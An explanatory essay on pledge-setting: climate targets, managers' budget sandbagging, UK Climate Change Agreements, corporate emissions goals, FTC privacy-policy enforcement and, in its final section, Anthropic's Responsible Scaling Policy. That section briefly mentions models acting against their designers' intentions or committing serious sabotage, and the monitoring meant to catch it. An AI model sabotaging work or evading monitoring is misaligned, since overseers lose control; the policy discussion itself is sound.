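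In 2021 the Biden administration promised to cut American emissions to 50–52 per cent below their 2005 level by 2030. In December 2024, after Donald Trump had won the presidential election, it promised a cut of 61–66 per cent by 2035. The Trump administration reversed Biden's climate policies and left the Paris Agreement years before either target was due. According to Greentech Lead, UNEP's 2025 report raised its projection of American emissions by about 1 billion tonnes after the reversal. Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American targets adds 0.06–0.07°C to projected warming.

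The United States over-pledged in this case, but the Biden administration may have been sincere. It got the benefit of making the promise, and its successor had to decide whether to carry it out. *Shaming Paris* (Melnick and Smith 2025) also treats climate pledges as a product of domestic electoral competition. An outgoing government has little reason to hedge against a failure that its opponents will have to answer for, and it may hope that they will find a bold target awkward to drop, though Trump's government dropped this one easily.

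Expert judgement therefore cannot settle whether governments under-pledge. Experts can assess whether a country has the institutions and public support to meet its target, but whether its government under-pledged depends on what it expected when it chose the target. Governments' own projections are better evidence of that, and Russia's showed that its 2030 target was padded. Comparing many countries' targets with their governments' projections at the time could show whether the gaps are wider where courts and voters can punish a government for missing its target.

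## Targets that companies and managers negotiate for themselves

Governments write their own climate pledges, but a sales manager or a cement maker often has to negotiate a target with someone who wants a higher one. Sandbagging, a form of under-pledging, means arguing for an easy target in such a negotiation. It works because the manager or company usually knows better than the other side what is achievable.

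A manager who sandbags may still work as hard as ever and beat the target comfortably, whereas one who holds back effort does less than she could this year to keep next year's target low.

Managers may sandbag even without a no-weakening rule. Suppose a manager earns a bonus of £1,000 for each percentage point by which sales growth beats the target, and she knows sales will grow by 10 per cent. She earns £2,000 if the target is 8 per cent and £6,000 if it is 4 per cent. She has no uncertainty to hedge against, and she would want the lower target even if she could change it at any time. In the simple model, b is negative for her, so her best promise is the lowest one her employer will accept. The economist Michael Jensen, quoted in CFO, a magazine for finance executives, argued in 2001 that tying bonuses to budgets encourages managers to lie, "low-balling targets and inflating results". He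 wanted companies to separate bonuses from budgets.

### Budgets that rise more easily than they fall

A company that sets a manager's target every year can use her past results to set the next one. Leone and Rock (2002), in *Empirical tests of budget ratcheting*, found that targets at the company they studied rose after managers beat them, but fell by less, if at all, after managers missed them.

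Suppose a company adds 80 per cent of any surplus to the next target, but subtracts only 30 per cent of any shortfall. A manager with a target of 100 achieves 110, so her target rises to 108. The next year she achieves 98, and her target falls only to 105. After a surplus of 10 and a shortfall of 10, her target is 5 higher than it was at the start. Her position resembles a one-way commitment, except that her employer raises the target.

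The asymmetry can have innocent causes. Aranda, Arellano and Davila (2013), in *Ratcheting Effect and the Role of Relative Target Setting*, point out that cautious accounting makes increases in reported earnings more lasting than decreases. A company that only wanted an accurate forecast would therefore adjust its targets more after good years than after bad ones. A company might also keep targets high after a bad year to give managers a reason to make lasting improvements.

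Managers have a reason to avoid beating a target by a wide margin if doing so raises the next one. Bouwens and Kroos (2011), in *Target ratcheting and effort reduction*, studied managers of retail stores whose next sales target depended on current sales. Managers who were ahead of target after three quarters reduced their sales activity in the fourth, and those who did this were more likely to beat the following year's target. The company lost sales, and the year's total no longer showed how much the stores could sell.

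Later research casts doubt on how common this problem is. Leone and Rock's study and several similar ones each drew on evidence from a single company. Indjejikian, Matějka and colleagues (2012), in *Earnings Targets and Annual Bonus Incentives*, surveyed executives at 666 companies and business units. Poorly performing firms followed the familiar pattern, often raising targets after success and rarely lowering them after failure. Well-performing firms often lowered targets that executives missed and rarely raised those they beat. Executives who had beaten their 2008 target were 22 per cent more likely to meet the 2009 one than those who had missed it.

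The survey took place between May and July 2009, during a severe recession. Even successful firms had reason not to ask for higher profits then, which might explain some of the leniency. But *The Ratchet Effect*, which uses nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, also found that success made the next target easier. Targets rose after a good year, but managers rated the new ones as less difficult than the old.

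A target can rise and still become easier to meet. Suppose a manager with a target of 100 expects to sell 102, then finds a customer who would raise her sales to 110 every year. If the company raises the target to 104, her expected margin grows from 2 to 6, so she has little reason to turn the customer away. The effect in the surveys was stronger where successful managers had more private information and where long-term commitments were more credible, which suggests that some companies deliberately let managers keep part of the gain.

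Trust seems to matter too. Strategic Finance's *Reversing the Ratchet Effect* describes research by Bol and Lill on bank managers who had already met their annual target. Managers who trusted their supervisors not to raise the next target much kept up their performance in the following quarter, while those with little trust let it fall.

When a company promises not to punish success, managers have less reason to hold back effort, but they can have more reason to sandbag the first target. Suppose a manager negotiates a first target 10 units below what she will achieve. If the company removes all the slack after one year, she gains 10 units in total. If it removes half of what remains each year, she gains 10, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, for a total approaching 20. Such a company therefore has to be more careful about the first target.

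Some targets are also too hard. In the 2009 survey, managers were 24 per cent less likely to meet a target of zero earnings than other targets. Indjejikian and colleagues think firms were reluctant to budget for a loss even when they expected one. Managers who want an easy target can't always get one if a realistic forecast looks bad.

### The UK Climate Change Agreements

In April 2001 the British government introduced the Climate Change Levy, a tax on business energy use that added about 15 per cent to a typical company's energy bill. To protect energy-intensive industries from foreign competition, the government offered them an 80 per cent discount on the levy if they signed a Climate Change Agreement, which set a target for energy use or carbon emissions. *The impact of a carbon tax on manufacturing* (Martin, de Preux and Wagner, 2014) describes how the parties negotiated these targets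 and what happened afterwards.

The negotiations had two levels. The environment department first agreed a 2010 target for each sector with its trade association, along with interim targets every two years. The department signed 44 of these umbrella agreements. Further agreements then set out what each plant or group of plants had to do. Sectors could choose the year from which they measured progress, and more than two thirds chose one before 2000. Some went back as far as 1990, so improvements they had made long before the negotiations counted towards the target.

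A plant with a pre-tax energy bill of £1 million would pay a levy of about £150,000 a year, or £30,000 with the discount. It would save the same £120,000 whether its target was demanding or trivial, so its owner had nothing to gain by agreeing to more than the weakest target that officials would accept.

On average, the targets required energy efficiency to improve by 11 per cent between 2000 and 2010. They looked demanding against the government's forecast of a 4.8 per cent improvement without the agreements, but less so against two other forecasts for British industry. One put the improvement at 9.5 per cent, which meant the agreements required only 1.5 points more over ten years. The other, which included the effect of the levy, put it at 11.5 per cent, which meant industry could meet the targets by doing what it was already expected to do.

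The early results far exceeded the targets. The agreements were supposed to save 2.5 million tonnes of carbon a year by 2010, but in 2002, at the end of the first compliance period, the sectors reported savings of 4.5 million tonnes. In that period, 88 per cent of plants or groups of plants complied, rising to 98 per cent in the second and 99 per cent in the third.

A collapse in steel production accounted for 2.6 million tonnes of the first-period savings. Steel had an absolute target, set on its total energy use, so making less steel counted as progress. These savings took no effort, but the industry wasn't necessarily sandbagging, because it may not have foreseen how far output would fall. Without steel and the three other sectors with absolute targets, the estimated savings were still 3 million tonnes, and they rose to 4.3 million by the third period.

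### Effort or easy targets

Companies might have beaten their targets because the agreements made them try harder. Paul Ekins and Ben Etheridge, whose work Martin and colleagues discuss, argued that managers found cheap ways to save energy once they had to measure and compare its use. On this view, the levy and the agreements together saved more carbon than a levy without discounts would have. The argument relies on official estimates of the savings, which may be too high if the government underestimated what industry would have saved anyway.

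Martin and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing plants with agreements to plants that paid the full tax. The plants that signed agreements were larger and used more energy, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. The researchers therefore made use of the eligibility rules. Only plants with certain polluting activities could sign an agreement, which excluded some energy-intensive plants. A factory making glass containers was eligible, for example, but one recycling them was not, although both used a lot of energy. Before 2001, energy use had followed similar trends in eligible and ineligible plants.

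The table shows the estimated effect of paying the full tax instead of having an agreement, for the years up to 2004.

| Outcome | Approximate difference (%) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Energy spending as a share of output | −18 | Yes |
| Electricity use | −23 | Yes |
| Natural gas use | +17 | No |
| Total energy use | −2 | No |
| Carbon dioxide emissions | −8 | No |
| Employment | +8 | No |

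Fully taxed plants cut their energy intensity and electricity use by much more than plants with agreements, which suggests that the agreements prompted smaller savings than the full tax did. Martin and colleagues also found no sign that the full tax reduced employment or closed plants. The government had offered the discount to prevent both.

The evidence that the agreements achieved less than the tax is stronger for electricity use and energy intensity than for total energy use and carbon. Martin and colleagues conclude that the full tax reduced emissions by 8.4 to 22.6 per cent, but the upper figure assumes that emissions fell as much as electricity use. Their estimate for total energy use is close to zero and too imprecise to rule out a change of 20 per cent in either direction.

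The comparison also does not show that the agreements achieved nothing, since plants with agreements could have made some effort and still done less than fully taxed plants. But a simulation by Cambridge Econometrics found that the sectors would have met their targets without the agreements. This result and the size and speed of the over-achievement suggest that the sectors beat their targets mainly because the targets were easy.

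Fear of being unable to weaken a target later probably explains little of the slack. The department could adjust targets afterwards to allow for changes in output or product mix. A plant that missed its target kept the discount if its sector as a whole succeeded, as about 250 plants or groups of plants did in 2004. Others could buy emission allowances, usually for £7 to £15 per tonne of carbon, while the full tax was equivalent to £16 to £31 per tonne, depending on the fuel. These escape clauses kept k low, so a company worried only about missing its target did not need much slack.

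Bargaining explains the slack better. Officials did not know what it would cost each firm to save energy, and the firms had reason not to tell them. The government may also have been unwilling to bargain hard for fear of harming British exporters. A target could therefore be easy because firms understated what they could achieve or because officials knowingly asked for little, and the companies' results alone cannot show which.

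### Corporate emissions targets that expired in 2020

A company can publicly announce a climate target without anyone's approval. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) examined what happened to such targets when they came due. They studied 1,041 companies that had targets for 2020 and had reported to CDP, which collects climate data from companies. The targets called for cutting emissions by about 24 per cent on average, and nearly all covered most of the company's direct emissions or those from the energy it bought.

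| Outcome | Companies | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8 |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7 |

The researchers counted a target as having disappeared if the company stopped reporting on it to CDP before the final results were due, without having met it. They left out companies that had stopped reporting to CDP altogether. Only 15 per cent of the disappearances occurred in 2020, so the pandemic does not explain most of them.

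Some of these companies had replaced the old target with a more ambitious, later one, while others seem to have dropped a target they expected to miss. Jiang and colleagues could check outcomes for companies with total emissions targets. Of those whose targets had disappeared, 63 per cent would have missed them. If the same proportion held for all 320, about 28 per cent of the sample would have fallen short, more than three times the reported failure rate.

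Failures also received little publicity. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed, and only 26 of the 78 acknowledged the failure. Twelve companies issued press releases about the outcome of their targets, and all twelve had met them. News media covered three of the failures and none of the targets that disappeared. In an interview for Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), Lu called this selective disclosure and said the researchers' data agreement prevents them from naming the companies whose targets disappeared.

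Companies that missed their targets suffered no detectable fall in share price, media sentiment or overall environmental ratings compared with those that met them. Yet companies had benefited from announcing the targets, because their media sentiment and environmental ratings improved afterward. In the simple model, this means the benefit of promising (b) was positive and the penalty for missing a target (k) was close to zero, so we would expect companies to promise far more than they could deliver.

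Yet most of the companies met their targets. If they had hedged as in the simple model, a failure rate of 28 per cent would imply that k was about 3.6 times as large as b. They may have feared a penalty that never came, since few companies had reached the end of such a target before. They may also have promised what they already planned to do, or reported their success generously. The reports still carried some information, because Jiang and colleagues found that companies reporting success had cut emissions more than those reporting failure.

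More ambitious targets were no more likely to fail. One possible reason is that companies promise large cuts only when they expect them to be easy, which may also be true of national pledges. Another is that companies quietly dropped the hardest targets, which would then not be counted as failures. Either way, an outsider cannot tell from the size of a promised cut how much effort it will take.

*Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (2025), also by Jiang, Kim and Lu, identified 2,417 announcements and found that share prices tended to fall after them. They fell more when the company's disclosures were more credible, and companies with larger falls later cut their emissions more. The earlier study found no significant reaction, but it could test only 90 companies. Investors apparently expect a believable target to cost the company money, so a company that wants praise without that cost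 has a reason to keep its promise vague.

Companies that miss their targets may be penalised, but mainly if they admit it. Kraft Heinz and FedEx both acknowledged missing a target, and headlines reported it. Over the following two weeks or so, their shares underperformed expectations by 5.8 and 4.2 per cent respectively, and both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two cases are weak evidence, since other news could have moved the shares. But if companies are penalised for admitting failure, they can avoid the penalty by staying silent, without setting easier targets.

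This matters for any attempt to raise k. Targets disappeared more often in countries that had carbon pricing or required environmental disclosure. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies there faced more pressure to succeed and found it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it openly. A penalty for failure makes companies promise cautiously only if they can't escape it by abandoning the promise. Escaping this way is harder when a regulator enforces the promise as written.

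### Finding out what is achievable

Sandbagging is hard to detect because whoever receives a promise knows less than the party making it. An employer can partly close this gap by comparing managers. Aranda and colleagues studied 376 branches of a travel retailer, all selling the same products, between 2002 and 2006. The company raised a branch's target by more the next year if that target had been low compared with what similar branches achieved. A manager who had argued for an easy target therefore could not keep it just by avoiding a large surplus.

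Another approach is to reward managers for sharing information. Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012) note that slack may sometimes be necessary to persuade managers to reveal what they know, or to help a unit respond to an uncertain environment. If a company responds to every honest forecast with a harder target, managers will soon stop giving honest forecasts. On this view, the successful managers in the surveys got easier targets partly in return for their candour. Slack can then benefit both sides, as in Beshkar and colleagues' account of tariff ceilings, even though the manager knows more than her employer.

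Comparing parties with one another works less well when they negotiate together. Suppose every cement maker knows that a new kiln will cut energy use by a tenth. Officials who compare plants won't learn about this saving until somebody installs the kiln, and a trade association that bargains for the whole sector has no reason to mention it.

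## Privacy policies enforced against the companies that wrote them

British manufacturers had to negotiate their energy targets with the government, but a company with a website usually writes its own privacy policy, explaining what personal data it collects and how it will use that data. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can take action against a company that breaks its policy.

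*The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) traces this system to the late 1990s, when few American laws limited what online businesses could do with personal data. Companies posted privacy policies voluntarily, partly to win customers' trust and partly to persuade politicians that new laws were unnecessary. By 2000, 88 per cent of websites in a random sample made at least one statement about privacy. Solove and Hartzog argue that enforcement made such statements credible. In the simple model, this means the FTC raised both the benefit of making a promise (b) and the penalty for breaking it (k), so its involvement did not necessarily give companies a reason to promise less.

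### Broken promises as deception

Federal law prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under the FTC's definition, a company deceives consumers if what it says or leaves out is likely to mislead a reasonable person about a matter that affects their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone.

In 2000 the FTC sued Toysmart, a bankrupt online toy shop that had promised never to give customers' data to third parties and then tried to sell it. Two years later the FTC acted against the drug maker Eli Lilly, which had promised to protect customers' personal information but accidentally disclosed it in an email to 669 people. The FTC blamed the mistake on poor training and a lack of checks.

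Nearly all these cases end in a settlement in which the company agrees to change its practices and may have to delete data or accept regular outside assessments. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first broken promise, but it can ask a court to fine one that violates a settlement. Google paid $22.5 million in such a case.

The FTC brings few privacy cases. It filed nine complaints in 2002 and 24 in 2012. But lawyers study each settlement almost word by word for signs of what the agency will do next. A large company that expects scrutiny has good reason to word its privacy policy carefully, though a small website has little to fear.

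### Weaker terms for data already collected

Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading courses, promised customers that it would not sell, rent or lend their data without consent. In a December 2001 policy that the FTC (2004) quoted in its complaint, Gateway also promised to notify customers of any material change and let them opt out. According to FindLaw's *Privacy Policies*, Gateway began renting data to marketers in April 2003. It did not revise its policy to allow this until June, and it did not contact existing customers.

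Gateway broke its promise by renting out data before June, which was deceptive. The FTC also objected that, after the change, Gateway applied the new terms to data it had collected under the old ones. The agency called this unfair, a separate legal category for practices that cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. It was the FTC's first case over a material change to a privacy policy.

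Under the 2004 settlement, Gateway could share data collected before 20 June 2003 only if the people concerned expressly agreed. It needed the same consent to apply any later material change to its privacy policy to data it already held. *Website Privacy Policies* (Gotshall, 2004) quotes Howard Beales, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau: "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played."

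The settlement bound only Gateway, and the FTC told Visa that the settlement did not change the separate law on financial privacy. But the agency raised the same objection in its 2012 case against Facebook, which had made public some profile information that users could previously restrict.

A company can therefore strengthen its privacy policy at any time, and weaken it for data it has yet to collect, but it needs each person's consent to weaken it for data it already holds. Suppose a company has promised its 1 million customers not to share their records, and it gains 200,000 new customers a year. A marketer offers $2 per record. If the company could apply a new policy to everyone, it would earn $2.4 million in the first year. If it has to ask its existing customers and 5 per cent agree, it can share only 250,000 records and earns $500,000. The loss from being unable to go back on a strict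 promise grows with the amount of data the company gathers under it.

Gotshall warned that a website cannot apply new terms to old data just by reserving the right to change its policy. A company that wants to keep its options open has to include them in what it says about the data, for example by writing "We may share your information with partners."

The demand for AI training data shows why a company might want that option. A company that promised in 2015 to use customers' messages only to deliver them could hardly have foreseen how valuable those messages would become. If it had instead reserved the right to use them "to improve our services", it could at least argue that this includes training a model.

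In a February 2024 blog post, *AI (and other) Companies*, the FTC warned that it might be unfair or deceptive for a company to start using customers' data for AI training and to tell them only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms (quoted in Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data*, 2024). The law firm Loeb & Loeb, in *FTC Guidelines on Using Consumer Data for New AI Projects* (2024), took the warning to mean that retroactive changes require consent.

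A blog post does not bind the FTC, and Solove and Hartzog note that the agency can depart from its own guidance. The FTC's leadership changed in 2025, so the warning may not predict which cases it would bring now. But the principle is much older than the post, and the FTC has applied it under both Republican and Democratic presidents.

### Enforcement beyond the literal text

The FTC's enforcement has gone beyond the exact words of privacy policies. If it had not, vague wording would have protected companies almost completely. Of the 154 complaints that Solove and Hartzog analysed, 87 clearly relied on deception and 46 on unfairness, which does not require a broken promise.

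The social network Path told users that it automatically collected "certain information", such as their IP address and browser type, but it also collected the contacts stored on their phones. The words "such as" left room for other kinds of data, but the FTC treated the list as misleadingly incomplete. Sears disclosed in a long licence agreement that its software would track customers' online browsing. The FTC objected that this did not adequately inform customers that the software monitored nearly everything they did online, including secure sessions.

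Companies that promise nothing can also face enforcement. BJ's Wholesale Club had made no promise about data security, but in 2005 the FTC called its weak security an unfair practice. Solove and Hartzog compare this development to the common law, in which courts gradually turn general principles into specific rules. In their account, the FTC increasingly judges companies by industry standards and consumers' expectations. Critics, including the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that the agency was exceeding its authority.

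A vague policy can still give a company more freedom than a clear one. Bradley's *Privacy Policy Indeterminacy* points out that the company's own decision makers interpret its policy more often than anyone else, when they consider whether a plan is allowed. The policy restrains them only if it rules out the plan even on a reading that favours the company.

### How the texts have changed

In *Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation*, Reidenberg, Bhatia and colleagues (2016) developed a method for scoring how vague a privacy policy is. In the sentence "we may share some information as needed", for example, "may" leaves open whether the company shares anything, "some" leaves open how much, and "as needed" leaves open when. They used software to rate a set of policies, and compared disclosures required by the government with those companies make in response to the market. This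 comparison can show whether regulating disclosures makes them clearer, but not whether enforcement makes them vaguer, because companies can face enforcement over both kinds.

Two larger studies used the Internet Archive to follow policies over time. *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Acar and colleagues, 2021) covers 1,071,488 English-language policies from more than 130,000 websites. The median length rose from 876 words in early 2009 to 1,522 in late 2019. The median reading level rose from grade 11.9 in 2000 to 13.2 in 2019, beyond the end of American high school. The share of policies containing "may include" rose by 24 percentage points from its lowest to its highest level, and the share containing "may collect" rose by 22 points.

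The researchers suggest that policies may be becoming more ambiguous, but longer policies would contain more of these phrases even if the style of writing had not changed. If a phrase had a 5 per cent chance of appearing in any 100 words, it would appear in 36 per cent of policies with 876 words and 54 per cent of those with 1,522.

In *Privacy Policies Across the Ages*, Wagner (2022) studied 56,416 different texts from 2,181 websites, dating from 1996 to 2021. She counted "obfuscating words" such as "significant" and "mainly", and trained software on 115 hand-labelled policies to classify what companies said about their practices.

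| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 2,159 (2011) | 4,191 (2021) |
| Obfuscating words in the median policy | 227 (March 2018) | 304 (June 2020) |
| Policies that report sharing identifiable data with third parties | 61% (2009) | 48% (2021) |
| Policies that report sharing data without specifying whether it is identifiable | 42% (2009) | 45% (2021) |

The number of obfuscating words rose mainly because policies became longer. But the share of sentences with at least one such word also rose steadily, reaching 72 per cent in 2021. This is better evidence of vagueness, although sentences also became slightly longer. Wagner also takes the figures on sharing as a sign that policies are becoming vaguer, rather than that companies are sharing less. The evidence for this is thin, because unspecific statements increased much less than specific ones decreased.

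By contrast, Thomas Linden and colleagues, whose work Amos and colleagues cite, compared privacy policies from 2016 and 2019 and found that they had generally become more specific.

### Whether enforcement made policies vaguer

None of these studies isolates the effect of enforcement, and European law alone could explain many of the changes. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires specific disclosures and allows serious penalties. Wagner found that about 20 per cent of websites updated their policies in a typical month before then, compared with more than 40 per cent in mid-2018. Between March and June of that year, policies that mentioned the GDPR grew by an average of 928 words, while the others grew by 159.

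Companies also had new products to describe, many of which collected new kinds of data, and lawyers may have added cautious phrases out of habit. Another possibility is that companies write the terms their customers prefer, which Marotta-Wurgler (2016) considers in *Self-Regulation and Competition in Privacy Policies*.

The timing makes it hard to separate these causes. The FTC brought its first internet privacy case in 1998, when policies were only beginning to spread, so there was hardly any period when promises were widespread but unenforced to compare with later years. The Gateway case gives a clearer date for a before-and-after comparison, but about four-fifths of the policies Amos and colleagues collected are from 2010 or later.

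Some evidence also fits poorly with the idea that companies were hedging. In Marotta-Wurgler's sample of 249 policies, 27 per cent claimed to comply with a specific privacy guideline, but these policies generally did not meet its requirements. A company worried about the FTC could have left out the claim. Amos and colleagues found that 26 per cent of policies in 2019 mentioned web beacons, invisible images used for tracking, although another study had found beacons on 95 per cent of the 10,000 most popular websites. The samples differ, and some companies may have relied on links to their partners' policies, but many seem to have had little fear of being caught.

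A bigger problem is that the studies do not measure overhang. A company has an overhang if it reserves the right to share data but never does so. Its policy could be identical to that of a company that has no overhang because it does share data, and describes this vaguely. To tell them apart, researchers would have to compare each policy with what the company does with the data, ideally both before and after 2004. Ideally they would also include organisations outside the FTC's jurisdiction, such as many non-profits.

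The evidence that enforcement leads companies to promise less is therefore only suggestive. The Gateway rule gives them a clear reason to reserve rights they may want later. By some measures policies have become vaguer, but that could have happened without the rule.

### The duty to publish a policy

At first, a company could avoid most of the risk by promising nothing. Solove and Hartzog note that without a policy or a specific law, the FTC would have had nothing to enforce. Legislators have since taken this option away from many companies. Federal laws passed in 1998 and 1999 require children's websites and financial institutions to provide privacy notices. Since 2004, California has required commercial websites that collect personal data from its residents to post a policy. Amos and colleagues describe this as a de facto national requirement, since few websites can exclude Californians.

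A company can meet a duty to disclose without promising much, for example by stating truthfully that it collects as much data as it can and sells it to anyone who will pay. But it has to say this publicly, where customers and journalists can see it, and the FTC can then compare the statement with the company's conduct.

The duty may also make policies vaguer for reasons unrelated to hedging. If a company has to describe a practice before it has settled the details, it will probably write "may" where it would otherwise have written nothing. More detailed requirements can limit this, but companies do not always meet them. The GDPR requires companies to explain people's rights over their data and to give contact details. In 2021, 67 per cent of the policies in Wagner's archive explained users' rights to see, edit and delete their data, and 71 per cent gave contact details, although the GDPR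 may not apply to every website in the sample. California's SB 53 similarly requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but leaves them considerable freedom over how much to promise.

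## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from a strict first text to a looser one

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, published the industry's first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. SB 53 made such documents compulsory in California more than two years later. Anthropic wrote the policy itself, and no rule stopped it from weakening the text later, so the hedging explanation gives no reason to expect a weak first version. The first version was strict, and in 2026 Anthropic withdrew the policy's most demanding promise.

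### Safety levels and the implied pause

Anthropic (2023) announced that the policy addressed catastrophic risks, in which an AI model directly causes large-scale devastation. Someone could misuse the model, for example to make a biological weapon, or the model could act on its own against its designers' intentions. According to the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the approach followed a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. ARC Evals, now called METR, tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

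In the policy, Anthropic promised to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached certain capability thresholds. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 applied to the models of the time. ASL-3 required stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. Anthropic described these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what such models would require.

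Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the second version, described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The sentence remained in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the 2026 rewrite. Under the policy, if tests showed that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and users could still get around the filters meant to prevent this, Anthropic would have to hold the model back until the filters worked. If it could not develop the safeguards for the next level in time, it would also have to stop training more capable models.

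A country that accepts a tariff ceiling knows what the ceiling requires, even if it does not know how much protection it will want later. Anthropic, by contrast, promised safeguards that nobody had yet designed, and their due date depended on how fast its AI models improved. If Anthropic had also expected a heavy penalty for backing out, the simple model would have predicted a much more cautious text.

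### The escape clause

The policy always had an escape clause, but Anthropic changed its terms. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The example in that version was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it.

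The second version, in October 2024, covered a much more likely situation. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If it did, Anthropic would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

METR had proposed a similar clause in 2023. A cautious developer could continue if it had exhausted other remedies, including lobbying for regulation, and thought its competitors' progress posed an unacceptable risk. But it would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. As with antidumping laws, having to justify itself in public would discourage a developer from using the clause too freely.

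The wider clause made Anthropic's pause depend on what its competitors did. Anthropic left the thresholds in place, and the clause was in a footnote, so many readers still thought the company had promised to pause whatever others did. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct this impression. For a while, the company could get credit for an unconditional promise it had not made.

### Small changes before the rewrite

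The table summarises the changes since the first version, drawn mostly from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Some of the changes are hard to classify as looser or stricter.

| Version | Date | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider escape clause; six months between assessments instead of three | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
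| 2.1 | March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | None |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No implied pause; strongest security becomes a recommendation to the industry | Regular reports on risk; public safety goals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | None (mostly clarifications) | None (mostly clarifications) |
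| 3.2 | April 2026 | None | An oversight trust can request external review |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Mixed changes to a weapons threshold | Mixed changes to a weapons threshold |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Fewer employees are sure to see unredacted reports | Anthropic must disclose redactions |

Anthropic had trouble keeping even some of the minor promises in the first version. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) lists several lapses the company found in 2024. For example, it finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. It doubled the three-month interval between assessments, arguing that the deadline had led its teams to test often instead of well.

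Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, followed the same pattern on a more important subject. The ASL-3 security standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders, on the grounds that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference to the risk. That may be right, but Anthropic adopted this view just before it began applying ASL-3 safeguards to its models later that month.

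### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks every developer should do. The table shortens both lists.

| Capability of the AI system | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
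| Helps expert teams make new and more destructive weapons | Extend protections of that strength to more uses; advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups |
| Has enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage | Report on its abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Make a strong argument that it will not do so |
| Automates or greatly speeds up AI research | Carry out specified security and monitoring projects; publish reports on risk | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, insiders and the AI itself |

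The second and fourth recommendations would probably require security at about Level 4 on a scale devised by RAND, an American research organisation. Williams and Freund say this would be enough to stop a state from stealing a model. Under the old policy, Anthropic planned to make this level its ASL-4 standard, which it would have had to meet alone. The company had also promised that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, it would prepare a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It dropped that promise and replaced the threshold with a much higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one year.

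Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not reach the entry-level threshold, but that it was becoming harder to be confident of this. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which the old text did not yet strictly require. At the same time, it was preparing to give up a promise that might soon have required it to do even more.

Anthropic over-pledged in the sense that it promised a future pause and then proved unwilling to stay committed to one. It did not lower any safeguard already in place, as Williams and Freund stress, and it did not say that it had passed a threshold and ignored its own rule. A company that withdraws a promise before it falls due has not broken it in the way Gateway Learning did by renting out data while its privacy policy still forbade this. But people who had relied on the promise still lost much of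 its value.

The escape clause had already made the pause conditional, so the two policies differ in practice mainly when Anthropic knows little about its competitors. Under the old policy, it started from strong safeguards and could lower them if it found that others were careless. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them in some cases if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. For example, it will delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument for safety, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic says it will often lack the information to know whether these conditions hold. In those cases the new policy leaves the decision to the company, whereas the old one would have favoured a pause.

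### Public goals and Risk Reports

Version 3.0 requires two new kinds of document in place of the pause. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (making AI systems act as intended). For example, Anthropic aims to develop a way of attacking its own safeguards that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to report openly on whether it meets them.

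Anthropic says it will try not to make the goals less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them. It paired this mild no-weakening rule with goals it intended to be "ambitious but achievable". It also promises that its ASL-3 protections will stay at least as strong as they are now, though the details may change. Anthropic already had those protections and knew roughly what they cost. These choices fit the simple model, in which a party promises firmly when it knows what it will want and cautiously when it does not.

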